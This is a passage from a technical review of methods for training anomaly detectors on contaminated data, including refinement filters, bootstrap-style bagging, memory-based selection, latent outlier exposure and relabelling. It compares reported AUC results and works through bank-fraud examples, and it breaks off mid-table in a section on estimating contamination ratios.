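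The method also improved detection on other data. MVTec AD is a standard set of photographs of 15 industrial products and materials, some of them defective. With 10% contamination, refinement raised CutPaste's AUC by 4.9 points. Yoon and colleagues removed from the test set the defective images they had put in the training set, so the gain can't come from spotting the same defects again. On a table of network connections, 2.5% of them attacks, refinement nearly doubled the baseline's F1. The gain was smaller for telling dogs from cats, which Yoon and colleagues attributed to the two animals' similar features.

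They also ran partial versions of the method with 6% contamination, which separate the benefit of using several classifiers from the benefit of dropping images. These are AUCs, times 100:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, nothing dropped | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| Five classifiers, nothing dropped | 86.2 | 91.1 |
| Images dropped for the final classifier, but not for the feature network | 88.5 | 91.8 |
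| Images dropped for both, with the five classifiers as the final detector | 89.0 | 92.2 |
| Images dropped for both, by majority vote | 89.3 | 92.5 |
| Full method: images dropped for both, by unanimous rule | 91.0 | 93.7 |

On CIFAR-10, using five classifiers adds only 0.7 points if they don't filter anything. Dropping images before fitting the final classifier raises the gain to 3.0 points, and also cleaning the feature network's training data raises it to 5.5. Nearly half of the gain comes from better features, and a method that refines only the last stage would miss that part. The unanimous rule beats a majority vote by 1.7 points, so on this dataset it is worth losing some normal images to remove more anomalies. The differences on MVTec AD are all in the same direction, but they aren't statistically significant because each product has only a few hundred images.

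The five classifiers do worse as the final detector (89.0) than a new classifier fitted to the filtered images (91.0). This makes sense, because each of the five was fitted to a contaminated subset. They are accurate enough to flag likely anomalies, but they still treat some anomalies as normal.

None of these versions filters with a single classifier fitted to all the data, so they don't show how much the splitting contributes. In a separate test at 10% contamination, Yoon and colleagues varied the number of subsets and got much better results with several than with one. The benefit levelled off at around ten. Splitting adds little computation because the classifiers are simple and the network that is slow to train isn't retrained for each subset. The whole filter adds 13.1% to the training time on average.

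### Holding out the whole detector

In Bootstrap Aggregation Anomaly Filtering (BAAF), no part of a detector learns from the images that it scores. McIntosh and Albu (2026), in *BAAF*, treat the detector as a black box, so any one-class classifier will do. The procedure is as follows:

1. Split the training set at random into n "bags" that don't overlap.
2. Train a separate copy of the detector on each bag.
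3. Let each copy score all the images outside its own bag, and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.
4. Fit a mixture of two Gaussian curves to the scores, one for low scores and one for high scores. The cutoff is the point where the two curves cross.
5. Drop an image if a majority of the copies that never saw it score it above the cutoff.
6. Train a final detector on the remaining images, and use only this one from then on.

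Steps 1 to 5 can also run several times with new random bags, in which case a majority vote over the runs decides which images to drop. The main configuration uses four bags and one run.

Ordinary bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, samples with replacement, so the same anomaly could end up in several bags and several copies of the detector would memorise it. McIntosh and Albu sample without replacement to prevent this. They also weight each image by one minus its score when fitting the curves, so that extreme anomalies have little influence on the cutoff. Fitting the cutoff to the data means the user doesn't have to supply a contamination ratio. Implementers should follow the paper's text rather than its pseudocode, which reverses the inequality for step 5 and would drop the normal images.

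They tried BAAF on eight detectors and MVTec AD, with four bags and one run. In the contaminated condition, 10% of the training images are defective. These are AUCs, times 100:

| Detector | 10% contamination, blind training | 10% contamination, with BAAF | Clean data, blind training | Clean data, with BAAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyDino | 67.1 | 95.1 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| PatchCore | 77.2 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
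| Reverse Distillation++ | 78.4 | 95.7 | 98.5 | 97.1 |
| EfficientAD | 88.8 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| Dinomaly | 93.0 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| DFM | 63.0 | 86.6 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| FastFlow | 77.3 | 89.9 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| PaDiM | 64.8 | 85.3 | 89.7 | 86.2 |
| **Average** | **76.2** | **93.3** | **96.2** | **94.5** |

Contamination lowers performance by 20 points on average, and BAAF recovers 17.1 of them. AnomalyDino and PatchCore, which store patches and compare new ones with them, gain 28 and 21 points. EfficientAD and Dinomaly, which learn to reproduce features, lose less to contamination and gain less than eight points.

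On clean data, BAAF lowers every detector's AUC, by 1.7 points on average, because it drops normal images that the final detector could have learned from. PatchCore loses only 0.1 points, while DFM loses 4.3. If a user knew only that the data were either clean or 10% contaminated, filtering would raise the expected AUC, averaged across detectors, when the chance of contamination was above about one in eleven.

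That calculation makes BAAF look better than it should, because the evaluation is overlapping, meaning that some of the test defects are also in the training data. A detector trained on the unfiltered data has already memorised those defects, so filtering has a lot of room to improve the results.

The results depend on the data as well as the detector. On VisA, another set of factory images with 12 kinds of product, the AUC of PatchCore with BAAF falls from 96.0 on clean data to 91.0 with 10% contamination. SoftPatch, a version of PatchCore that removes suspicious patches instead of whole images, reaches 89.3 in the contaminated case. On MVTec AD, the two methods tie at 98.4 when BAAF uses three runs.

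BAAF can find only the anomalies that its detector can find. This matters for logical anomalies, where every part of an image looks fine but the combination is wrong, as with a juice bottle that contains no juice. PUAD, a detector designed for such cases, has an AUC of 92.3 when trained on clean data and 81.1 with 10% contamination. Adding BAAF raises the AUC on contaminated data to 84.9, which recovers about a third of the loss.

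McIntosh and Albu report two extensions of BAAF that made results worse. The first used a different detector for each of the four bags, in the hope that their errors would differ, but the final PatchCore model scored 97.2, against 98.3 when PatchCore did all the filtering. The second applied BAAF to methods that already tolerate contamination. SoftPatch lost 0.8 points, and FUN-AD, which learns from its own pseudo-labels, fell from 96.5 to 83.7. McIntosh and Albu attribute these drops to the smaller training set that BAAF gives each copy of the model.

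The method makes training slower but doesn't affect the speed of the final detector, except for a slight gain in detectors that end up storing fewer patches. If training once takes time t, then k runs with n bags take t(kn + 1). The main configuration, one run with four bags, therefore takes 5t, and three runs with four bags take 13t. The formula applies to detectors that train for a fixed number of steps, because training on a quarter of the data then takes as long as training on all of it. Where training time grows with the amount of data, training on four quarter-sized bags takes about as long as one full training, so the main configuration only roughly doubles the total time.

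### Are two anomalies rarely alike?

McIntosh and Albu argue for BAAF from the observations that anomalies are rare and that there are far more ways to be anomalous than to be normal. For example, a photograph of one screw has countless defective versions, each with a different scratch or a different object lying on top. They conclude that the chance that two independently drawn examples are both anomalous and alike is close to zero, where "alike" means similar enough that a detector trained on one would accept the other.

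This conclusion holds for two examples, but a training set that contains anomalies usually contains many. For the filter to work, each anomaly must be unlike most of the others, or at least unlike those in most of the other bags. The combined probability doesn't quite measure this. It is so small largely because, at 10% contamination, two random examples have only a 1% chance of both being anomalous.

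As a rough calculation, suppose that any two anomalies have a 2% chance of being alike, independently of the rest. A product in MVTec AD has about 27 defective training images at 10% contamination. With four bags, an anomaly escapes the majority vote if at least two of the other three bags contain a lookalike, so about 4% of anomalies escape. With ten times as much data and the same contamination ratio, there are 270 anomalies, and about 84% of them escape. A unanimous rule with five subsets does much better, because an anomaly needs a lookalike in all four other subsets to escape, but about 19% still escape in the larger dataset.

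So if anomalies recur, collecting more data can make this kind of filter worse. McIntosh and Albu argue that the longer a detector is in use, the more likely it is to encounter an anomaly that resembles one it was trained on, but they don't apply this point to the filter.

The premise also weakens the case for filtering, because scattered anomalies do little harm. McIntosh and Albu acknowledge that ordinary one-class detectors do nearly as well as contamination-tolerant ones when the test set shares no anomalies with the training set. Filtering by held-out scores is therefore most useful for anomalies that recur often enough to matter at test time, but not so often that most bags contain a copy.

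Their experiments test the premise in three ways. The first is the number of bags. With PatchCore and 10% contamination on MVTec AD, one run gave these AUCs, times 100:

| Bags | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 88.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 |

Two bags work badly, which McIntosh and Albu attribute to the defects in this dataset being too similar to one another. With two bags, only one copy of the detector can score each image, so one lookalike in the other bag is enough to hide a defect. Repeating the process with new random bags doesn't help, as five runs gave an AUC of 87.9. That would be expected if many defects have several lookalikes, because at least one would nearly always be in the other bag. With four bags, the lookalikes have to be in two of the other three, and the AUC rises by ten points. The small decline at eight bags is probably due to a shortage of training data,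 since each copy then trains on only seven images for toothbrushes, the smallest category.

The second test raises the contamination ratio. With six bags and three runs, the AUC falls from 99.2 on clean data to 98.1, 97.2, 94.9 and 93.8 at 10, 20, 30 and 40% contamination. The filter recall stays above 92% throughout. At 40%, the filter precision is 89.1%, so from 1,000 training images, 400 of them defective, the filter would drop about 368 defective images and 45 normal ones, leaving a set that is about 5% defective. This is surprisingly good for a method that assumes anomalies are rare, though the dataset has only a few kinds of defect per product (hazelnuts have four).

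In the third test, the contaminating images for each product come from its largest category of defect, plus any images that combine several defects. They make up 12% of the training images on average. The paper's text describes the result as worse than with 20% randomly chosen defects, but its table shows it as slightly better, at 97.8 against 97.2. The fairer comparison is with 10% random defects, where the same configuration reached 98.3. Having defects of one kind therefore lowers the score by about half a point, and the filter still removes 93.8% of the defective images.

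That is reassuring about defects of the same type, but it doesn't test near-identical anomalies, because two scratches on different metal nuts can differ in length, angle and position. Near-identical anomalies are common in other settings. Most attacks in the http dataset would very probably have a lookalike in every bag, as would the thief's hundreds of one-dollar purchases.

Other work on images disagrees about how much anomalies have in common. *Image Anomalies* (2018), a review, states that anomalies generally "lack statistical coherence", which is why most researchers don't treat detection as a classification problem. It also describes industrial applications that look for a known, recurring defect, such as damage to railway tracks. *Anomaly Clustering* (2021) groups images of defects by type and reports promising results, although existing clustering methods did poorly on the task.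 Such grouping would be impossible if defects of the same type had nothing in common.

Lookalikes do no damage if they are all in the same bag. When McIntosh and Albu apply BAAF to video, they therefore assign whole clips to bags. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if they distributed the frames at random, a cyclist riding through a pedestrian area would appear in every bag. A bank could likewise group all payments from one card or to one merchant, and a factory could group all items from one shift. Grouping requires knowing in advance which examples belong together, and it would still miss a thief who uses a hundred different cards at a hundred shops.

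### Many small samples instead of a few bags

Held-out scoring is harder when contamination is higher, because every bag then contains many anomalies of many kinds. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection*, encountered this problem on Real-IAD, a set of 150,000 photographs of 30 kinds of industrial object. They split the training images into five subsets, trained a copy of the detector Dinomaly on each, and averaged each image's score over all five copies, including the copy trained on that image. They then trained a final Dinomaly on the 40% of images with the lowest averages.

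At every contamination ratio, the filter kept fewer anomalies when the data was split into three, five or seven subsets than when a single model was trained on everything, and five subsets worked best. But the final detector was better than SoftPatch only up to 10% contamination. At 20% its AUC was 89.8 against SoftPatch's 90.5, and at 40% it was 87.0 against 89.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to normal images no longer dominating the subsets, so that each copy of the model learns to reproduce the anomalies too.

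They didn't report results for Dinomaly without their filter. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) reported these in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, along with results for their own method, which uses many small samples of the data instead of a few bags. The table shows AUCs on Real-IAD, times 100, from two sets of experiments that may differ in details.

| Method | Clean | 10% | 20% | 40% |
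|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly, blind training | 92.4 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Dinomaly with Zhang and colleagues' filter | 93.4 | 91.5 | 89.8 | 87.0 |
| Dinomaly with Memory-Distilled Selection | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 91.0 |

Zhang and colleagues' filter seems to add almost nothing on contaminated data. It removes a good share of the anomalies but also discards 60% of the images at every contamination ratio, and the two effects may roughly cancel out. Memory-Distilled Selection keeps the AUC almost level up to 20% contamination and loses only a little over a point at 40%.

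The method begins with 100 "partial memories", each of which stores the patches of a random 10% of the training images. A patch's score is its distance to the nearest stored patch, averaged over the 100 memories. Each image is in only about ten memories, so about 90 of the distances come from memories that don't contain it. The other distances are zero because each patch matches itself, but this changes the ranking little, since normal and defective images have about the same number of zeros. The paper's pseudocode samples individual patches, but the appendix specifies whole images. The difference matters because, with individual patches, almost every memory would contain some patches of the image it was scoring.

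Small memories help because of how many neighbours a patch has. Suppose that 5% of all training patches lie within some distance r of a normal patch, but only 0.5% lie within r of a patch showing a defect. If a memory holds m randomly drawn patches, the chance that none of them is within r is (1 − 0.05)^m for the normal patch and (1 − 0.005)^m for the defect:

| Patches in memory (m) | Normal patch has no close match | Defect has no close match | Difference |
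|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 35 points |
| 50 | 8% | 78% | 70 points |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |

Normal and defective patches are easiest to tell apart with a memory of intermediate size, because a very small memory has no close match for most patches of either kind and a very large one has a match for nearly all patches, including the defects.

Safarov and colleagues prove a general version of this. The expected distance to the memory is always larger for the anomaly than for the normal patch, and the gap is approximately a weighted sum over all distances r. If the memory holds m patches and π is the share of training patches within r of the normal patch, the weight at r is m(1 − π)^(m−1), which rises with m until m = −1/ln(1 − π) and then falls. The theorem assumes that a normal patch has at least as many neighbours as an anomalous one at every distance. This means that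 anomalies don't form dense clusters, which is a milder version of McIntosh and Albu's premise. A hundred near-identical defects could violate this assumption, and a small memory would then make them look more normal than an unusual normal patch.

Safarov and colleagues first train a network, from random weights, so that its reconstruction errors match the averaged memory scores. This step benefits from networks' tendency to fit the majority first. They then train the network further on the images that look most normal, starting with the half that has the lowest scores and later using a larger set. They gradually replace the original scores with the network's own current scores when choosing these images.

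With Dinomaly as the network, the AUC on MVTec AD at 40% contamination rises from 87.4 to 99.2, again in an overlapping evaluation. Tests of partial versions of the method help to explain the gain. In those runs, blind training at 40% contamination reached 90.5, and the memories used directly as the detector reached only 92.2. A new network that started learning from images chosen by the memory scores reached 98.9, and the full method, which adds the intermediate training stage, reached 99.2. Yoon and colleagues' ablation also found that models trained on small contaminated samples are mediocre detectors but are good at choosing the training data for a better one.

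The intermediate stage and the selection help more with locating defects within an image than with deciding whether an image has one. At 40% contamination, the average precision for individual pixels is 54.8 with blind training, 56.9 after the intermediate stage and 68.1 after training on the selected images. If the intermediate stage runs too long, the network starts to memorise the defects and gets worse at locating them, and without labels there is no way to know when to stop. Selection makes the stopping point much less important, since the final results were stable over a wide range of stopping points.

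Like BAAF, Memory-Distilled Selection makes detection worse when there is little to remove. Safarov and colleagues suspect that this is because it leaves out some informative normal images. On VisA, it lowers Dinomaly's AUC from 98.5 to 97.5 when the training data are clean. At 2% contamination, the AUC is about the same with blind training (97.4) and filtering (97.3), and at 10%, filtering raises it from 93.6 to 97.4.

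## Dropping suspects, down-weighting them or training against them

The filters described so far delete their suspects, or at least leave them out of the next round of training. Other treatments are possible. Most trainable detectors minimise a loss that is low for examples that look normal, and the treatments differ in the weight they put on a suspect's loss:

- Blind training gives every example a weight of 1.
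- Down-weighting gives a suspect a weight between 0 and 1.
- Dropping gives it a weight of 0.
- Training against it gives it a negative weight, such as −1, so the detector learns to score it higher.

Anomalies are scarce and informative, and a negative weight lets the detector learn from suspected ones. A bank that deletes a suspected fraud gets cleaner data on legitimate payments but may lose one of its few examples of fraud. However, the suspect may be a legitimate payment, such as a honeymooner's first purchase abroad, and a negative weight would then teach the detector that such purchases are fraudulent.

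### Outlier exposure

Training against anomalies is safest when the labels are certain. Hendrycks and colleagues achieved this in 2018 with a method called outlier exposure. According to Qiu and colleagues, it adds examples from a related domain to the training data and treats them as anomalies. For example, someone building a detector for photographs of dogs could add photographs of furniture.

A second loss handles the added examples. For example, a network might learn to recognise which of four rotations an image has undergone. The usual loss on normal images is low if the network gives the right rotation a high probability, while the second loss, on the outliers, is low if it gives each rotation a probability of 25%. *AOE* (2026), a paper about the same technique for classifiers, derives the size of the correction for each option, which is the predicted probability minus the uniform one.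 If the network gives an outlier probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the corrections are 0.45 downwards for the first option and 0.15 upwards for each of the others. Training makes the network's predictions uncertain for inputs that resemble the outliers, and a detector can use this uncertainty as an anomaly score.

*GAMR* (2026) points out that suitable outliers are often hard to get. One way round this is to fit a Gaussian distribution to each class of normal data and sample artificial outliers from it. But artificial outliers may not resemble the fraud a bank encounters.

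### Latent Outlier Exposure

A contaminated training set already contains real outliers, but they are unlabelled. Latent Outlier Exposure (LOE), a method by Qiu and colleagues, estimates their labels while training the network.

LOE needs two opposed losses, computed with the same network. The normal loss L_n is low for examples that look normal, and the anomaly loss L_a is low for examples that look anomalous. For Deep SVDD, which maps normal examples close to a centre, L_n is the squared distance from the centre, d², and L_a is 1/d². If the label y_i is 1 for a suspect and 0 for any other example, the joint objective is

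L = Σ [(1 − y_i)·L_n(x_i) + y_i·L_a(x_i)].

LOE minimises this over the network's weights and the labels. The labels must add up to αN, where N is the number of examples and α is the assumed ratio. Without this constraint, the method could label every example anomalous and map them all very far from the centre. The loss would then be close to zero, but the detector would be useless. Patra and Ben Taieb describe the constraint as a guard against degenerate solutions.

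If the weights stay fixed, the best labels are easy to find. Changing an example's label from 0 to 1 changes the total by L_a − L_n, so the αN examples with the largest L_n − L_a should get the label 1. Here are four examples for Deep SVDD:

| Distance from the centre | L_n | L_a | L_n − L_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | −3.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.11 | 8.89 |

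With an assumed anomaly ratio of 25%, LOE labels the example at distance 3 as anomalous, and the total loss is 5.36. The loss would be 10.5 if LOE labelled the example at distance 2 instead, and 14.25 if it labelled none.

Ranking by L_n − L_a gives the same order as ranking by L_n alone for Deep SVDD, but not for every detector. The two orders can differ for neural transformation learning (NTL), which Qiu and colleagues mostly used. NTL creates several altered versions of each example and gives each version a probability p, which is high if the version is more similar to the original than to the other versions. L_n is the sum of −log p over the versions, and L_a is the sum of −log(1 − p). An example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.25 has a slightly higher L_n than one with 0.5 and 0.5 (1.49 against 1.39). But LOE ranks the second as more suspicious, because the first has a version that looks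 clearly normal, which raises its L_a.

Training alternates between the labels and the weights. For each batch of examples, LOE does the following:

1. It computes L_n − L_a for every example.
2. It labels the fraction α with the largest differences as anomalous.
3. It takes one gradient step on the joint objective, with those labels fixed.

If every update lowers the objective and both losses have a lower bound, the procedure converges to a local optimum, but as with the concentration steps of MCD, convergence doesn't show that the labels are right. Applying the constraint to each batch also causes some labelling errors. With 10% contamination, a batch of 128 examples contains about 13 anomalies on average but can easily contain 8 or 18, and LOE labels 13 either way. Qiu and colleagues note that this bias vanishes for large batches.

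This is the hard version of LOE. Qiu and colleagues also propose a soft version, because hard labels can be overconfident. The soft version picks the same number of suspects but gives each a label of 0.5, so a suspect's loss is the average of L_n and L_a. For Deep SVDD, this average is (d² + 1/d²)/2, which is lowest at d = 1, so training pulls in suspects further away than 1 and pushes out closer ones. For NTL, the average is lowest when every probability is 0.5. With hard labels, training pushes suspects away without limit.

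At test time, LOE uses only the normal loss as the anomaly score, because the anomaly loss reflects the anomalies in the training set and future anomalies may differ. Training on the anomaly loss still affects the score, since the two losses share a network.

### Results on images and tables

Qiu and colleagues trained the same detectors in four ways: blind, with dropping, with hard labels and with soft labels. The table shows AUCs multiplied by 100. The MHRot detector learns to recognise rotations and shifts. The last two rows show how well the detector locates defects within an image.

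| Data and detector | Contamination | Clean data | Blind | Dropping | Hard LOE | Soft LOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NTL | 10% | 95.7 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10, MHRot | 10% | 88.2 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 86.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, NTL | 10% | 94.7 | 85.0 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| MVTec AD, NTL | 10% | 97.4 | 94.2 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| MVTec AD, NTL | 20% | 97.4 | 89.4 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
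| MVTec AD, NTL, locating defects | 10% | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| MVTec AD, NTL, locating defects | 20% | 97.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 93.3 | 96.1 |

On CIFAR-10 with NTL, dropping suspects recovers half of the 4.4 AUC points lost to contamination, and training against them recovers about four fifths. These runs gave LOE the true contamination ratio, though an error of five percentage points in that ratio lowered the hard version's AUC by at most 1.4 points.

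The results on MVTec AD are less clear. Hard labels are slightly worse than dropping suspects at 20% contamination, and they are worse than blind training at locating defects. Soft labels are within 0.02 points of dropping at locating defects, before rounding. Steering suspects towards a neutral position probably has much the same effect here as ignoring them.

Qiu and colleagues also tested 30 tabular datasets with 10% contamination. They used NTL and a second detector, internal contrastive learning (ICL), which learns how some columns of a table relate to the others. These are the mean F1 scores over the 30 datasets:

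| Detector | Blind | Dropping | Hard LOE | Soft LOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 40.6 | 56.6 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| ICL | 41.7 | 53.9 | 64.2 | 63.8 |

Training against suspects gains about ten points more than dropping them. This figure probably overstates the method's value, because the contaminating examples were noisy copies of test-set anomalies, so learning from them was unusually useful. The averages also hide some failures. On letter, the dataset of character images that Livernoche and colleagues' filter also handled badly, NTL's F1 is 36.4 with blind training, 44.4 with dropping, 25.4 with hard labels and 45.6 with soft ones. On optdigits, another dataset of handwritten characters, NTL with hard labels has a mean F1 of 41.7 and a standard deviation of 45.9 over five runs, so some runs must have worked very well and others hardly at all.

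### When blind training does better

Qiu and colleagues' last experiment used surveillance video of a pedestrian walkway, in which the anomalies are frames showing unusual objects or behaviour, such as a vehicle. These are AUCs for NTL, times 100:

| Contamination | Blind | Dropping | Hard LOE | Soft LOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 |
| 20% | 76.0 | 74.9 | 59.6 | 79.2 |
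| 30% | 66.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 | 71.5 |

At 20% contamination, dropping suspects is 1.1 points worse than blind training, which is well within the variation between runs. Using hard labels is 16.4 points worse, a gap larger than that variation.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the detector ranks its training frames with an AUC of 0.76, about as well as the blindly trained detector ranks test frames, and that the scores of normal and anomalous frames follow bell curves of equal width. Of 1,000 frames, 200 are anomalous and the method flags 200, but only about 92 of the flagged frames are anomalous and the other 108 are normal.

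Dropping the 200 suspects lowers the contamination ratio from 20% to 13.5%, but it also removes 108 of the most unusual normal frames. These effects could plausibly cancel out. Hard labels have the same benefit and drawback, but they also push all 200 suspects away from the normal data, though more than half of them are normal. Since neighbouring video frames are so alike, the network may well have to push one frame away while pulling the next one in.

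Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, compare dropping suspects with relabelling them as anomalies when each suspect changes the network only slightly. They derive that if the anomaly loss is the normal loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant, relabelling a suspect changes the error on new data in the same direction as dropping it, but by twice as much. By this reasoning, training against suspects should beat dropping them exactly when dropping beats blind training.

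Qiu and colleagues' results fit this on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where both treatments help, and on video at 10% and 20% contamination, where both hurt. The exceptions are MVTec AD at 20%, the defect-locating tests, and video at 30%, where dropping helps but hard labels do worse than dropping. The approximation probably fails there because relabelling a large share of the data is too large a change for it to hold, and wrong labels do more harm as they accumulate.

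On video, soft labels beat blind training at all three contamination levels, but at 30% they only tie with an older method by Pang and colleagues (2020), which trains on suspected normal and suspected anomalous frames as two classes. That method's AUC rises with contamination, from 68.0 at 10% to 70.0 at 20% and 71.7 at 30%, as one would expect of a method that learns mainly from the anomalies it finds.

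### The argument from filter precision

Yoon and colleagues argue against training on suspects because most of their own suspects were normal. In the earlier example of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 60 of them anomalous, their filter would flag 48 anomalies and 122 normal images. The detector then learns from the following examples:

| Treatment | Trained as normal | Trained as anomalous |
|---|---|---|
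| Blind training | 940 normal, 60 anomalous | none |
| Dropping | 818 normal, 12 anomalous | none |
| Training against suspects | 818 normal, 12 anomalous | 122 normal, 48 anomalous |

Dropping the suspects removes most of the contamination, even though most suspects are normal. Training against the same suspects gives the detector a set of "anomalies" that is 72% normal. On MVTec AD, where the filter's precision was 31.7%, the set is 68% normal.

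Wrong labels also do more harm than missing examples. Suppose the bank's data contain many first purchases abroad, and the filter wrongly flags 60% of them. If the bank drops those, the other 40% still teach the detector that such purchases are normal, though more weakly. If the bank instead trains the detector against them, the flagged 60% push up the scores of such purchases and the other 40% push them down, so on balance the detector learns that first purchases abroad are fraudulent.

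This argument is strong against training on the output of a filter like Yoon and colleagues', but weaker against LOE. The filter's unanimous rule deliberately flags too many examples, whereas LOE flags only as many as it assumes are anomalous, which would be 60 here. If 36 of those were real anomalies, the precision would be 60%, and LOE would train against 24 normal examples rather than 122. It would also leave 24 anomalies among the examples it trains on as normal, twice as many as the filter leaves.

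The two treatments therefore need different thresholds. A method that drops suspects can flag more examples, because its mistakes only remove some of the normal data. A method that trains against suspects should flag only those most likely to be anomalies. In principle, a method could train against the few highest-scoring examples and drop the next group.

Yoon and colleagues suggest also using a high-recall filter to choose examples for people to label. In the example above, investigators who checked all 170 suspects would find 48 frauds, against about 10 in 170 random payments. With these true labels, the bank could train against the frauds safely.

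Dropping also has a practical advantage, because it works even with a nearest-neighbour detector, which has no loss to reverse.

### Relabelling and reweighting since LOE

*RoCA* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies hard labels to time series and uses no labelled anomalies in the training loss. Its normal loss runs from 0 to 4 and measures how much the network's representation of a stretch of data differs in direction from a common centre. The anomaly loss is 4 minus the normal loss, and a separate setting controls its weight. During a warm-up of a few epochs, the method trains on the normal loss alone.

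Mou and colleagues compared RoCA with their earlier method COCA, which has no anomaly loss, using an F1 that counts each anomalous stretch once. On AIOps, a set of performance records from internet companies with 3.24% anomalies in the training data, F1 rose from 43.7 to 50.1, with standard deviations of 6.9 and 5.1 over ten runs. On UCR, whose training data are clean, F1 fell slightly, from 56.3 to 55.6. F1 also rose on two sets of water-plant readings, from 15.8 to 21.1 and from 4.3 to 14.5, although their training sets contain no recorded attacks. Mou and colleagues say that such data are prone to mislabelling and noise. If the labels are right, the gains on these two sets can't come from finding hidden attacks.

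Zhou and colleagues' method, IMPACT, also relabels suspects in time series, but it chooses them by their effect on the detector's errors. It needs ten labelled anomalies per class, as well as a validation set. It first trains a network on everything, treating the unlabelled data as normal. It then estimates how the loss on the validation set would change if a training example x counted slightly more. For one validation example v, this influence is

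influence(x, v) = −g(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x),

where g is the gradient of the loss on an example and H describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. If the sum over the validation set is positive, x is making the detector worse, and IMPACT changes its label to anomalous. The sign of the sum decides, so the method needs no assumed ratio.

Zhou and colleagues compared relabelling with the alternatives in two settings, with 2% of the training data contaminated. In one, the labelled anomalies came from all kinds of anomaly. In the other, they came from a single kind, and the detector had to find the rest. The table gives mean AUCs, times 100:

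| Treatment of the suspects | Labels from all kinds (8 datasets) | Labels from one kind (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as normal | 68.0 | 68.4 |
| Dropped | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| Relabelled as anomalous | 71.9 | 71.6 |
| Random examples relabelled instead | 65.4 | 65.0 |

When the labelled anomalies cover every kind, most of the gain comes from dropping the suspects, and relabelling them as anomalies adds only 0.9 points. Relabelling adds 2.0 points when the labelled anomalies are all of one kind, possibly because the suspects include other kinds. It beats dropping in all twelve comparisons, but in ten of them the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Relabelling random examples gives worse results than keeping the suspects as normal, so if the suspects are badly chosen, it would be better not to relabel them.

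Leeney, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Bayesian Anomaly Mitigation*, reweight examples instead of relabelling them. Their method is for ordinary classification with some wrong labels, and it learns three things together: a classifier, a model of what wrong labels look like, and how common wrong labels are among similar examples. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to an example's label, q the probability of that label if it is wrong, and π the share of wrong labels among similar examples. The probability that the label is wrong is then

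ρ = πq / [(1 − π)p + πq],

and the example's weight in training the classifier is 1 − ρ. If π is 0.1, q is 0.5 and the classifier gives the label a probability of 0.9, the weight is 0.94. If the classifier gives it only 0.01, the weight is 0.15.

The method doesn't need an assumed ratio either. LOE fixes the number of suspects so that the network can't flag everything. This method instead requires q, its model of wrong labels, to add up to 1 over all possible labels. q therefore can't give every label a high probability, and flagging an example whose label the classifier already predicts well makes the fit worse.

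Leeney and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels in four classes changed to a similar class, such as "dog" for a cat. It reached 81.4% accuracy, against 78.4% for ordinary training and 80.2% for the best of the other robust losses they tried. When they replaced 20% of all labels at random, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, with 85.8% against 86.2%. The method can't be applied directly to a contaminated anomaly-detection set, because every label there is "normal" and so no label differs from those of similar examples.

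In *Contamination-Resilient Anomaly Detection via Adversarial Learning on Partially-Observed Normal and Anomalous Data*, Lv, Su and colleagues (2024) avoid pseudo-labels, arguing that errors in them carry over into later stages of training. They use two small labelled sets, one normal and one anomalous, with perhaps tens or hundreds of examples each. They train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real data. If the generator were trained only on contaminated data, it would learn to produce anomalies as well.

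Lv and colleagues prevent this by mixing the labelled anomalies into the generator's output. If half of the real data are labelled normal examples and the other half are unlabelled data containing 10% anomalies, then 5% of the real data are anomalies. When labelled anomalies make up more than 5% of the mixture, any anomalies the generator produces make the mixture match the real data less closely. They prove that the generator then learns exactly the distribution of normal data, provided that normal and anomalous examples don't overlap and that the labelled anomalies cover every kind of anomaly. If a kind is missing, the generator learns to produce it along with the normal data.

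## Deciding how many examples to drop

A method needs a cutoff to separate suspected anomalies from the other examples, whether it drops them, down-weights them or trains against them. Suppose a bank has 1,000 payments, of which 50 are fraudulent. If it drops the 20 payments with the highest anomaly scores, at least 30 frauds stay in the training set. If it drops 200, at least 150 of those are legitimate, and they are probably among the bank's most unusual legitimate payments.

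Without labels, the bank can't tell whether it is dropping too many examples or too few, because the remaining data look more uniform either way. The right cutoff also changes with the contamination ratio, so a value that worked on one dataset may fail on the next. Other settings carry over more easily. For example, Yoon and colleagues found that five subsets worked well across datasets and contamination ratios.

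### Why the data don't determine the ratio

Dropping the right share of examples would require estimating the contamination ratio from the data. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that this is impossible without further assumptions, even for a learner with unlimited contaminated data and an unlimited sample of examples known to be normal. Refinement has much less information than that.

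Suppose a bank knows that 80% of legitimate payments are domestic and 20% are foreign. In its unlabelled data, 72% are domestic and 28% are foreign. Two different contamination ratios explain this equally well:

| Contamination ratio | Legitimate payments | Frauds | All payments |
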